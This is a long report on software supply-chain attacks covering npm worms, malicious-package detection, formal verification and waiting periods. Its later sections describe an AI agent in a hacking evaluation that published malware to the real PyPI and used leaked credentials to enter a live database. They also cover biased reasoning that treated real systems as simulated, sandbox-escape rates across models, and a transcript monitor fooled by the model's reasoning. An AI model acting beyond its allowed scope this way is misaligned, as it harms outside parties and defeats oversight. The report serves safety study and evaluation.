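The same analysis also describes a defence that doesn't depend on anyone reading the code. flatmap-stream needed only to transform data, so it had no reason to touch files. A sandbox around that one package would probably have stopped the attack. A sandbox around the whole program might not have, because the program was allowed to write files and flatmap-stream would have had the same permission.

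### How often reviewers catch a planted flaw

cargo vet can record that someone read the code, but not how well they read it. There is surprisingly little measurement of how often reviewers notice a deliberate flaw. The best-known experiment is small, and its authors withdrew it.

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used the term "hypocrite commits" for changes that look helpful but introduce a flaw. Wu and Lu (2020) describe their experiment on the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They prepared three patches of fewer than five lines each. Each patch addressed a real minor bug but would also have created a vulnerability. They emailed the patches to kernel maintainers from an account that did not reveal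 who they were. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they explained the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct fix.

PortSwigger's *University of Minnesota banned from Linux kernel contributions* reports that the flawed changes were accepted into the kernel. Wu and Lu say that the changes never got further than email, and that maintainers confirmed in all three cases that they would not apply them. Approval by email is still a failure of review, but three patches are far too few to estimate how often it happens. Wu and Lu also examined 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs. These show that reviewers miss flaws, but they can't be used to estimate how many flaws reviewers catch, because the sample includes only patches that got through.

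The maintainers had not agreed to take part. *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter from security professionals and academics to the conference's chairs, objected that the open-source developers were human subjects. Wu and Lu had not sought approval from their university's ethics board at the start, because they believed they were studying a process and not people. The board later agreed. Wu and Lu apologised for wasting maintainers' time. The conference's reviewers had scored the paper in the top 5% of submissions, according to Corbet (2021) in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*.

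In April 2021, another faulty patch arrived from the university. According to LWN, one kernel developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took it for more of the same research and told the sender to stop. The kernel community banned contributions from the university, and on April 26 Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper. They said they did so because they had made the community a subject of research without its knowledge or permission, and because they did not want their method to become a model for other studies.

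They now recommend getting community leaders to approve such a study beforehand. The test could still be fair if the leaders agreed and the ordinary reviewers did not know when it would happen. Until someone runs one, most of the evidence on human review comes from incidents, and it is mixed. Reviewers missed the XZ backdoor, but a maintainer refused an AI agent's pull request in the UK government test.

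### Tests of automated reviewers

Researchers can test software reviewers on thousands of examples without deceiving anyone. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in code. On average, Lily caught 90% of backdoors when it examined individual changes and 83% when it examined releases. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of harmless changes and 4.3% of harmless releases.

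Because malicious changes are rare, even these false alarm rates can mean that most warnings are false. Suppose one change in 10,000 contained a backdoor. Lily would raise about 20 false alarms per 10,000 changes and catch 0.9 backdoors on average, or about 22 false alarms for each backdoor caught. If one release in 10,000 contained a backdoor, there would be more than 500 false alarms for each one caught. The one in 10,000 rate is invented, and the ratio might be lower for a project that attackers have good reason to target. But a maintainer who has dismissed 500 false alarms may well dismiss a real warning too.

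*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a trial on a live registry, in which a detector scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so more than half its warnings were correct and one person could easily check them all. The trial could not measure how many malicious packages the detector missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

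Another problem with language models is that they may recognise a malicious package from their training data instead of working out what is wrong with it. *MalTotal* (2026) therefore included 260 malicious packages that appeared after the release of the two models it checked for this, and reports that its system still performed strongly. It also found that more expensive models were sometimes slightly better, but not by enough to justify their cost across millions of repositories. Cost is also a main concern in *CASHEWS* (2026), a system that prepares source code before a language model reads it. The price of a review matters more to a registry, which has to pay it for every upload, than to a company checking a few important updates.

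These tests may be easier than the real task. *CASHEWS* used 4,884 files, half of them malicious, but harmless packages far outnumber malicious ones on npm. Its malicious examples came from packages already confirmed as malicious, so the test leaves out any that were hidden well enough that nobody found them. The detection rate is therefore probably higher than it would be across all malicious packages.

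A reviewer can also reject a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) separates the verdict from the diagnosis, meaning whether the reviewer identified the actual flaw. The maintainer needs a correct explanation to decide whether the warning is worth acting on. According to the paper, the decisive evidence may also be in code that the change doesn't touch, so a reviewer who reads only the change can miss it.

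An attacker can also spread harmful changes over several pull requests. According to *PRWeaver* (2026), no earlier benchmark had systematically tested whether AI reviewers could connect evidence across pull requests. It tested three reviewers, including Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest using AI agents to keep watching what new contributors do, partly because agents don't get tired. This could have helped Collin, who was short of time and energy, but an agent watching Jia Tan would have seen about two years of almost entirely useful work before the first malicious change.

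### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Formal verification replaces a reviewer's judgement with a mathematical proof that a program has a particular property. Writing such a proof used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

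The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. Even billions of inputs leave most possible inputs untried. Anthropic turned the tests into mathematical statements covering every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote proofs of those statements, each verified by the proof checker Rocq. Claude also patched the bugs it found.

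Such a proof shows that the compiled test program will finish normally on every such input, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests call a library. They assume a single-threaded program running on Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor. Eight days later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof covering the whole run of a program for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V processors and harder to model.

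Because these proofs are about the compiled program, they don't require trusting the compiler. If a compiler like Thompson's had added something that broke the property, the proof would fail. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that having AI prove such properties of the code it writes is better than having people review that code. A language model can produce an invalid proof, but the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

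However, the checker tests only the property someone chose to state. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Their company sells formal verification, but the point is clearly right for hidden functions. postmark-mcp could have sent its secret copies of emails without crashing or misusing memory, and doing so would not have violated any property in the Anthropic project.

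Other properties would be more useful against a hidden function. The photo sorter's author could try to prove that it never opens a network connection, and if she succeeded, users would not have to trust her about that. No one could have proved that the malicious version of flatmap-stream never writes to a file. A useful property is harder to specify for a VPN or an email tool, because it has to distinguish the messages the user wanted from the ones they didn't. Somebody would have to define that distinction precisely, and a dishonest publisher has no reason to do so.

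### If an AI wrote the code

AI could write more code than people can read, which would leave reviewers less time for each change even if almost none of the code is malicious. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* reports that coding agents increase both the number of possibly insecure changes and the work of assessing them. Malicious packages were already becoming more common. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites a 156% rise in one year.

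The quality of the code may matter more than the amount. An outdated function exposed the event-stream attack, and slow logins exposed the XZ backdoor. An AI that writes cleaner code than these attackers did might not leave such faults. This is an inference from two cases, and AI-written code still has plenty of faults, but it suggests that such lucky discoveries will become rarer as models improve.

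But AI can also read code that no person would ever get to. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including 6,202 that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic sells the model, but outside security firms did most of the checking. They and Anthropic carefully assessed 1,752 of the serious findings and judged 90.6% to be real. These findings are mostly evidence about mistakes, though, and someone who deliberately plants a function can make it look like an ordinary part of the program.

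For small dependencies that nobody reads today, AI review probably helps defenders more than AI authorship helps attackers. An attentive reader on October 5, 2018 might have caught the event-stream attack 46 days earlier, and software can now read every release. The measurements from PyPI support this, although they date from a time when people wrote most of the malicious packages. The defenders' advantage is much less clear for a program like MaskVPN, whose code may contain nothing that looks out of place. It is also unclear how well a model would review code written by a copy of itself. Both copies might miss the same problems, so a reviewer from a different developer seems safer.

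People still have to act on what the reviewers find. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. A malicious package is quicker to deal with than a flaw in a legitimate one, because a registry can just remove it. But someone has to confirm the warning first, and in the case of event-stream, three weeks passed between the first odd message and someone understanding it.

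## The npm worms, and how fast malicious packages are found

The event-stream attack began with a single package and went undetected for 46 days. In September 2025, a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself from machine to machine, infected hundreds of npm packages. A security company made the attack public within about a day. The worm's author named it Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*.

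### How Shai-Hulud spread

The worm ran when a developer installed an infected package. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), it then searched the machine for credentials. If it found one for publishing on npm, it logged in as that developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and released them as new versions. Other people's tools downloaded those versions. Some of those people could also publish on npm, so the worm repeated the process with their packages.

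Walker's ANIMAL needed people to exchange tapes before it could reach a new site. Shai-Hulud spread through a registry that delivers new versions automatically, and the packages it infected already had users. But it needed credentials to spread, and *Updated and Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Targets CrowdStrike npm Packages* (Pandya, van der Zee and Brown, 2025) points out that it would eventually have run out of them. The worm could keep growing only while each infected machine led, on average, to more than one further infection. Removing packages and cancelling credentials both lowered that average.

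The infected releases in Pandya and colleagues' timeline run from 17:58 UTC on September 14 to 11:09 on September 16, about 41 hours. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, the company learned of the attack on September 14. It removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked npm uploads that contained known traces of the worm. The security company Socket, where Pandya and colleagues work, disclosed the attack on September 15, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

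The usual figure of 500 packages may be too high. Socket's list totals 526 packages, but it lists each infected version separately, and one package appears 17 times. Krebs on Security (2025) counted just over 180 packages on September 16, while the worm was still spreading.

### Later waves

On October 23, GitHub told the CERT Coordination Center that it had resolved the incident. A second worm appeared a month later. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) dates the first compromise to 03:16 GMT on November 24. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido detected the worm at 04:10, less than an hour later, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025).

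This wave infected 796 packages with a total of more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Datadog saw the last infected release at 18:00, about 15 hours after the first compromise. The infected versions of the main packages were removed earlier. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports that PostHog had deleted its infected versions by 09:30 UTC and Postman by 11:30, and that npm removed AsyncAPI's at 11:46. Two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, accounted for more than 60% of infections.

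Hackread compares more than 19,000 infected projects in November with about 180 in September, but the November figure mostly counts repositories that the worm created to hold stolen credentials, while the September figure counts packages.

Removing the packages did not undo the theft. Six days later the worm was still creating new repositories, and on December 1 more than 200 appeared in just over 12 hours. Wiz found that over 60% of the stolen npm credentials still worked at about that time. Only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines, and most of the rest were on automated build systems, which install packages without anyone watching.

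In 2026 the releases came faster. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes several waves:

- On April 29, attackers compromised four packages for SAP's business software, with about 570,000 weekly downloads between them.
- On May 11, the TanStack attackers published 84 infected versions in six minutes. By the end of the day, the worm had reached 169 npm packages.
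- On May 19, attackers used one compromised maintainer account to publish 639 infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

On May 12, someone published the worm's source code. The GitHub repositories containing it were taken down, but other attackers could have copied it by then, which makes later waves harder to attribute.

ChainDrop, a variant of the same worm, appeared in early August. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report that cites the security company StepSecurity, gives 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. Aikido counted over 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The packages had more than two billion monthly installs, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026).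 That is their normal traffic, and far fewer people must have installed an infected version.

Two smaller attacks in the autumn hit tools for building AI software. One hit MemOS, an open-source system that gives AI agents a memory. Malicious versions appeared on npm and PyPI between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on September 23 (林, 2026, *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*). Socket published a warning at 09:16, about seven hours after the first malicious version appeared (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*). The malicious code could republish itself in other packages, but three days later nobody had seen it do so.

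Tensorlake provides cloud services for AI applications. On October 8, its release system published one malicious version of its npm package. That version was no longer on the registry when The Hacker News published *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) later that day. The first malicious change had entered the project's public repository early on October 7, under a maintainer's name. It was publicly visible for about a day before the release, but apparently nobody raised an alarm.

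### Should a person approve every release?

After the September 2025 wave, GitHub announced that npm would allow only three ways to publish: from a maintainer's own computer with a second login factor, with credentials that expire within seven days, or through trusted publishing. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute told Krebs on Security that registries should be stricter and require a person's explicit consent to every release, with a second factor that phishing cannot defeat.

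Weaver's rule looks better in hindsight. The TanStack attackers published through trusted publishing, and according to the Russian report, ChainDrop began the same way, with a package called keyv. Both times, an automated system released the malicious version without a person's approval. His rule would inconvenience projects that release several times a day, and a maintainer might approve a malicious version without reading it. But a worm couldn't publish hundreds of versions in an hour if a person had to approve each one.

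### How long malicious packages last

Malicious packages in an older study went unreported for much longer than the worms did. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. On average, a package had been available for 209 days before anyone reported it publicly.

Scanning has improved since then, but part of the difference may come from how people count. Suppose attackers release 100 malicious packages on the same day. Scanners catch 80 of them after one day, and the other 20 go undetected for three years. A study done after one year would include only the first 80, with an average detection time of one day. If the study were repeated once all 100 had been found, the average would be (80 × 1 + 20 × 1,095) / 100, or about 220 days. Any recent set of cases has the same problem,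 because it leaves out the packages that nobody has found yet.

Some of the malicious packages found in 2026 had been on npm for a long time. In October, the security companies CloudSEK and Checkmarx described a campaign they call MALFEX. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) reports that one person appears to have published 12 packages since August 2023, eight of them malicious. The malicious ones could install programs that steal data or give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Three were still on npm when the report came out.

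One of the three, function-flag, accounts for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. Its author first published it in July 2024, so it averaged fewer than 50 downloads a day, and some of those were probably automated. The package's description credited "the Malfex team" and named its owner. MALFEX seems to have lasted because few people used or examined its packages, not because its author hid them especially well. According to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026), public advisories did not cover all the packages, so a tool that only looks up known threats could have missed some.

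The npm package indexed-btree imitated a legitimate package for keeping data in order. An npm user uploaded it on June 18, 2026, and it had millions of downloads when The Hacker News published *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) 96 days later, on September 22. Low use therefore does not explain why it wasn't reported sooner, though the article does not say when the package's author added the malicious code. The campaign may have brought in about €231,000 in cryptocurrency.

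Malicious code in established packages is usually found sooner. In September 2025, attackers compromised debug and chalk, two of the most widely used JavaScript packages. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Supply Chain Attack* reports that the exposure lasted about two hours, but that the malware was still present in about 10% of the environments in Wiz's data. A malicious version of jscrambler, a tool for protecting JavaScript code, came out on July 11, 2026, and was publicly known by July 13, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026).

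Indexed-btree had many downloads, so download numbers alone can't explain the difference. An established package has honest maintainers, which indexed-btree lacked, and the companies that depend on it watch it closely. The worms also drew attention by publishing many versions at once and filling GitHub with stolen credentials.

### What registry scanning can catch

Registry scanning means checking packages automatically as people upload them. The registry can scan a package before release, or a security company can scan it just after. A scanner may compare the package with known malware, examine what changed since the previous version, or run the package on an isolated machine and record what it does.

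The worms left many signs that scanners could detect. Unit 42 reports that one infected file in the June attack on Red Hat's packages was more than 20 times its normal size. Microsoft found that many ChainDrop releases had no matching change in the project's public source. Comparing releases with the source would not have exposed the malicious code in Tensorlake, because it was in the repository as well.

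Scanners can also miss malware that researchers have already documented. In September 2026, Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud worm in four new npm releases. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it had got past npm's malware scanning. This is discouraging, because known malware should be the easiest to detect.

Wiz found that 99% of infections in the November wave began during installation. npm has since stopped running packages' installation scripts automatically, which makes that kind of attack harder. But the malicious code in indexed-btree ran only when a program used the package, so the change did not stop it. Checkmarx takes this as a sign that attackers are adapting to the change.

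### A seven-day wait

A waiting period keeps a developer's tools from installing a version until it has been public for some time. If someone finds a problem during the wait and the registry removes the version, those tools never install it. Microsoft recommends using the waiting period built into npm.

Suppose the programmer with the photo sorter sets her wait to seven days and uses every package in the table. The wait applies to each new version of a package, even if the package itself is old.

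| Case | Malicious version released | Reported or removed | Would seven days have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| debug and chalk | September 2025 | After about two hours | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud | From September 14, 2025 | Public on September 15 | Yes |
| November wave | November 24, 2025 | Detected within an hour | Yes |
| TanStack wave | May 11, 2026 | The same day | Yes |
| jscrambler | July 11, 2026 | By July 13 | Yes |
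| MemOS | September 23, 2026 | After about seven hours | Yes |
| Tensorlake | October 8, 2026 | The same day | Yes |
| indexed-btree | June 18, 2026, or later | September 22 | Probably not |
| function-flag (MALFEX) | Latest version August 4, 2025 | October 2026 | No |

She would have avoided seven of the nine. ChainDrop and the May 19 wave probably belong with those seven, but Microsoft and Unit 42 do not say how quickly npm removed the infected versions. Attacks on well-known packages that are discovered quickly are more likely to make the news, so these cases do not show that a week's wait stops most malicious packages.

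A seven-day wait would have been too short for some earlier attacks. The malicious version of postmark-mcp came out on September 17, 2025, so the wait would have ended on September 24, the day before Koi Security exposed it. Two weeks would have been enough for that package, but not for XZ Utils, which took 34 days to discover, or event-stream, which took 46. Developers who wait that long also need a way to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

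An expert quoted in *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* recommends waiting to install new versions "so you're not the first to find a malicious package". An obvious objection is that if everyone waited a week, nobody would find the problem during that week, and everyone would then install the malicious version.

Scanners can examine a package before anyone uses it, and this largely works for code that looks or behaves badly as soon as someone tests it. The detector in the PyPI trial did not have to wait for victims. Security companies also compete to report attacks first, so they have a reason to look early.

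But users have found some attacks that scanners and reviewers missed, including event-stream and the XZ backdoor. The stolen credentials that made the November worm so visible also came from people who had installed it. If everyone waited to install new versions, there would be fewer such clues, though also fewer victims. Many people will not wait, so cautious developers benefit partly from the risks others take. A waiting period still seems worth having, provided scanners examine new versions during it.

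### If an AI published the package

According to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026), Amazon linked a surge in attacks on open-source software to a North Korean group. Amazon reported in August 2026 that generative AI was "already changing what malicious software packages look like" and that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems.

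In these cases people used AI as a tool, but the change in how the code looks would also matter if an AI acted alone. It would probably weaken scanners that check how code looks more than scanners that monitor what a package does, because a program that steals a password still has to read it and send it somewhere.

An AI's name on a code change is poor evidence that an AI, rather than a person, wrote it. In the April and May waves, attackers marked some of their changes as coming from Claude, according to Unit 42.

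An AI that publishes a malicious package, as Claude Mythos 5 has done, faces the same scanners as a person. If its package stole credentials as soon as someone installed it, there is no obvious reason it would last longer than the human-written worms. It could still do harm in that time. The debug and chalk attack, for example, spread widely in two hours. Fast detection limits how many machines an attacker reaches, but it does not necessarily end the attacker's access to those machines. Socket warns that the Tensorlake malware could keep that access even after the machine's owner removed the package.

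The fast discoveries are much weaker evidence about an AI that offers a useful program and leaves it harmless for a year. During that year scanners would have nothing malicious to find, and each version would pass the seven-day wait because it was safe. If the AI then added an unwanted function in an update, that version would have its own wait, which would give scanners another chance. They might catch the update quickly if it behaved as conspicuously as the worms. They would have a harder time detecting a small change in a program that already needs broad access, or instructions sent from a server, as in Clean Master.

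Under Weaver's proposal, an AI publisher would need a person to approve each release if the second factor were a physical key that someone has to touch. The approval would not show that the software was safe, but it would at least mean that someone knew about each release, which nobody did when the worms published theirs.

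## The malicious Python package published by Claude Mythos 5

People released the npm worms, but in July 2026 an AI agent published malware on a public registry without anyone telling it to publish anything. It was taking a test of its hacking skills, and the people responsible for the test did not find out until days later.

The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a language model that Anthropic makes available to partner organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercise. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

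One of the fictional company's documents told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. Instead, 15 real systems ran the package before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the security company's live database.

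Mythos 5 settled on this plan within its first 70 actions, but needed more than 1,300 further actions to get the package published. It was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time.

Anthropic found the incident only because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and identified this incident and two others on July 24. It found a fourth in August. The other three were break-ins that did not involve publishing software. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

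Anthropic did not say when the package went online, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) uses the disclosure date. In *Edition 14* (2026), the journalist Hakan followed up a tip and used public records to identify the package as mlflow-ui, uploaded on July 18. On that timeline, PyPI stopped the package within about an hour, but Anthropic took six days to discover that its own model had written it.

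### Why 15 systems ran it

Installing a Python package can run the code inside it, which is how Python packages normally work (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Incident*). A scanner that installs a new package to see what it does therefore runs any malicious code in it.

In September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 systems were scanners of this kind. If so, the package had no ordinary users. Hakan found 19 downloads through pip, Python's usual installer. That roughly matches Anthropic's count of 15 systems, since some scanners may have downloaded more than one of the three versions the model published.

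Hakan treats mlflow-ui as an imitation of mlflow, a real package that was downloaded 778,243 times that day. Hakan calculates that if one percent of those downloads had been of mlflow-ui instead, it would have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials. The one percent is an assumption, and the actual downloads give no sign that anyone confused the two packages. The name came from the exercise, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model was trying to attract mlflow's users.

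The case shows that an AI agent can publish a package by itself and, at least briefly, use the access it gains. It is not evidence that people would adopt an AI's software, because the package, unlike the free VPNs and browser extensions, offered nothing useful. Sharma writes that no human attacker was involved at any step, which is right about the publishing, but people had told the model to break into something.

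Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection against malicious packages and runs a similar scanner, so he has an interest in the lessons he draws, but they are sensible. StepSecurity runs each package in a fresh environment that it destroys afterwards, keeps no useful credentials there, and records every network connection. The scanner that leaked its credentials evidently kept them where the package could read them. Anthropic reports no similar loss from the other 14 systems.

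### Anthropic changes its mind

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to behave as its developers intend. There was a reasonable case for this. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, and realistic details are common in such exercises. Proper isolation would also have prevented the incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took much the same view the next day in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, where he compares the incidents with OpenAI's and says the lessons about containment remain the same.

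Anthropic's July account relied heavily on what the models had written in their reasoning. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

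Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, kept the operational explanation but added two alignment problems. In its full reassessment on September 9, Anthropic called them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when that could cause harm). Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them.

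In one test of bias, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in the results of only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but it seldom did so while pursuing its plan.

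Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

### Replaying the run with different evidence

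These answers still depend on the model's self-reports, so Anthropic used resampling to test whether changing the evidence changes what the model does.

1. Researchers cut the transcript just before an important decision.
2. They edit what the model has just seen, for example by adding details that point to a real website or a fake one.
3. They let the model continue from there many times, while another Claude model simulates the computers it contacts.
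4. They compare its actions with those in replays of the unedited transcript.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly the same as without the evidence. At an earlier point, evidence that the internet was real, or that it was simulated, also made no significant difference to what it did. If it had gone ahead because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have made it more cautious.

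When researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. This partly supports the July account, because the model's behavior changed when it was certain the target was real. Strong evidence that the target was real did not change its behavior, which is a problem for any agent that has to judge an uncertain situation.

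Researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. In July, Anthropic had suggested that clearer instructions at the start would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such instructions might have kept it from forming the plan, but these replays are a reason not to rely on an instruction given more than a thousand actions earlier.

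In the replays, the simulated computers may not respond as real ones would, and the model can see its earlier reasoning, which may encourage it to continue. AI graders also classified most of the results. These limitations affect the exact percentages more than the comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts.

It is less clear whether the model internally recognized that the internet was real. Anthropic looked for signs of this using tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. The output contained such a sign for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. The tools can produce false output, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, but the case for biased reasoning is strong without it.

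Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning, correctly, that the websites were simulated. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It released a version without that training, partly because employees found the released version more usable, and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment that supports this view, a version with more alignment training averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

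### How often other models did the same

One run can't show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that recreated the main behaviours from these incidents and from a UK government test. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It also gave the models ordinary technical tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox.

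| Model | Severely harmful action in the simulated exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. But four older models had lower rates than either of them in the simulated exercise, so those results look more like one unusually bad model than steady progress. The sandbox results are more encouraging, since the two newest models made the fewest attempts.

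These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. The 82% is therefore not the chance that Mythos 5 would publish malware if given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, in the UK test, which took place on the real internet. That figure covers a different set of actions, so it is only a rough comparison.

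### Which monitors would have caught it

Anthropic also ran the incident transcripts through several monitors that had not been active during the tests.

Anthropic's new blocking monitor, which stops an agent that probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic built the monitor after discovering the incidents, so this result is less impressive than if the monitor had already existed.

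The classifiers that block hacking on Anthropic's publicly available models would have stopped the run almost immediately, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a properly isolated exercise too, which is why testers turn them off. But they also flagged more than 40% of the turns when researchers showed them only the model's actions, and one flag is enough to end a session. Partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without these classifiers, and Anthropic said in August that it was still developing rules for those partners.

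The permission check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a few replays, the model often tried something similar after a refusal, and the check blocked it again. Anthropic thinks the check would have stopped the model. But it would have refused only 7% of the actions in one of the other incidents, so it isn't dependable in general.

The monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the package. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When that reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. Automated code review could have a similar weakness. If an AI reviewer reads the author's explanation along with the code, a confident explanation might lead it to accept something it would otherwise flag.

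### What outsiders have checked

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its models. Its reassessment is more credible than its first account partly because it is less flattering. Anthropic has also published the 1,022-page transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so others can check its interpretation.

There are two outside investigations. On September 9, Anthropic announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had agreed to examine the incidents with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The initial term was eight weeks, which the two could extend. METR does not appear to have published findings by early December. Irregular said in July that its investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

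### Which defences the incident tested

Hakan reports from PyPI's log that the package was quarantined within 18 minutes of publication, so Anthropic's figure of about an hour may count the time until its final removal. Anthropic credits PyPI's own security systems with the removal. Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an Austrian news report, credits a security expert in Vienna who spotted the malware and warned of it. Both could be right if the warning prompted PyPI's systems to act. Heute's headline claims that the expert prevented a "digital inferno", but this is a large exaggeration because the package seems to have reached only scanners.

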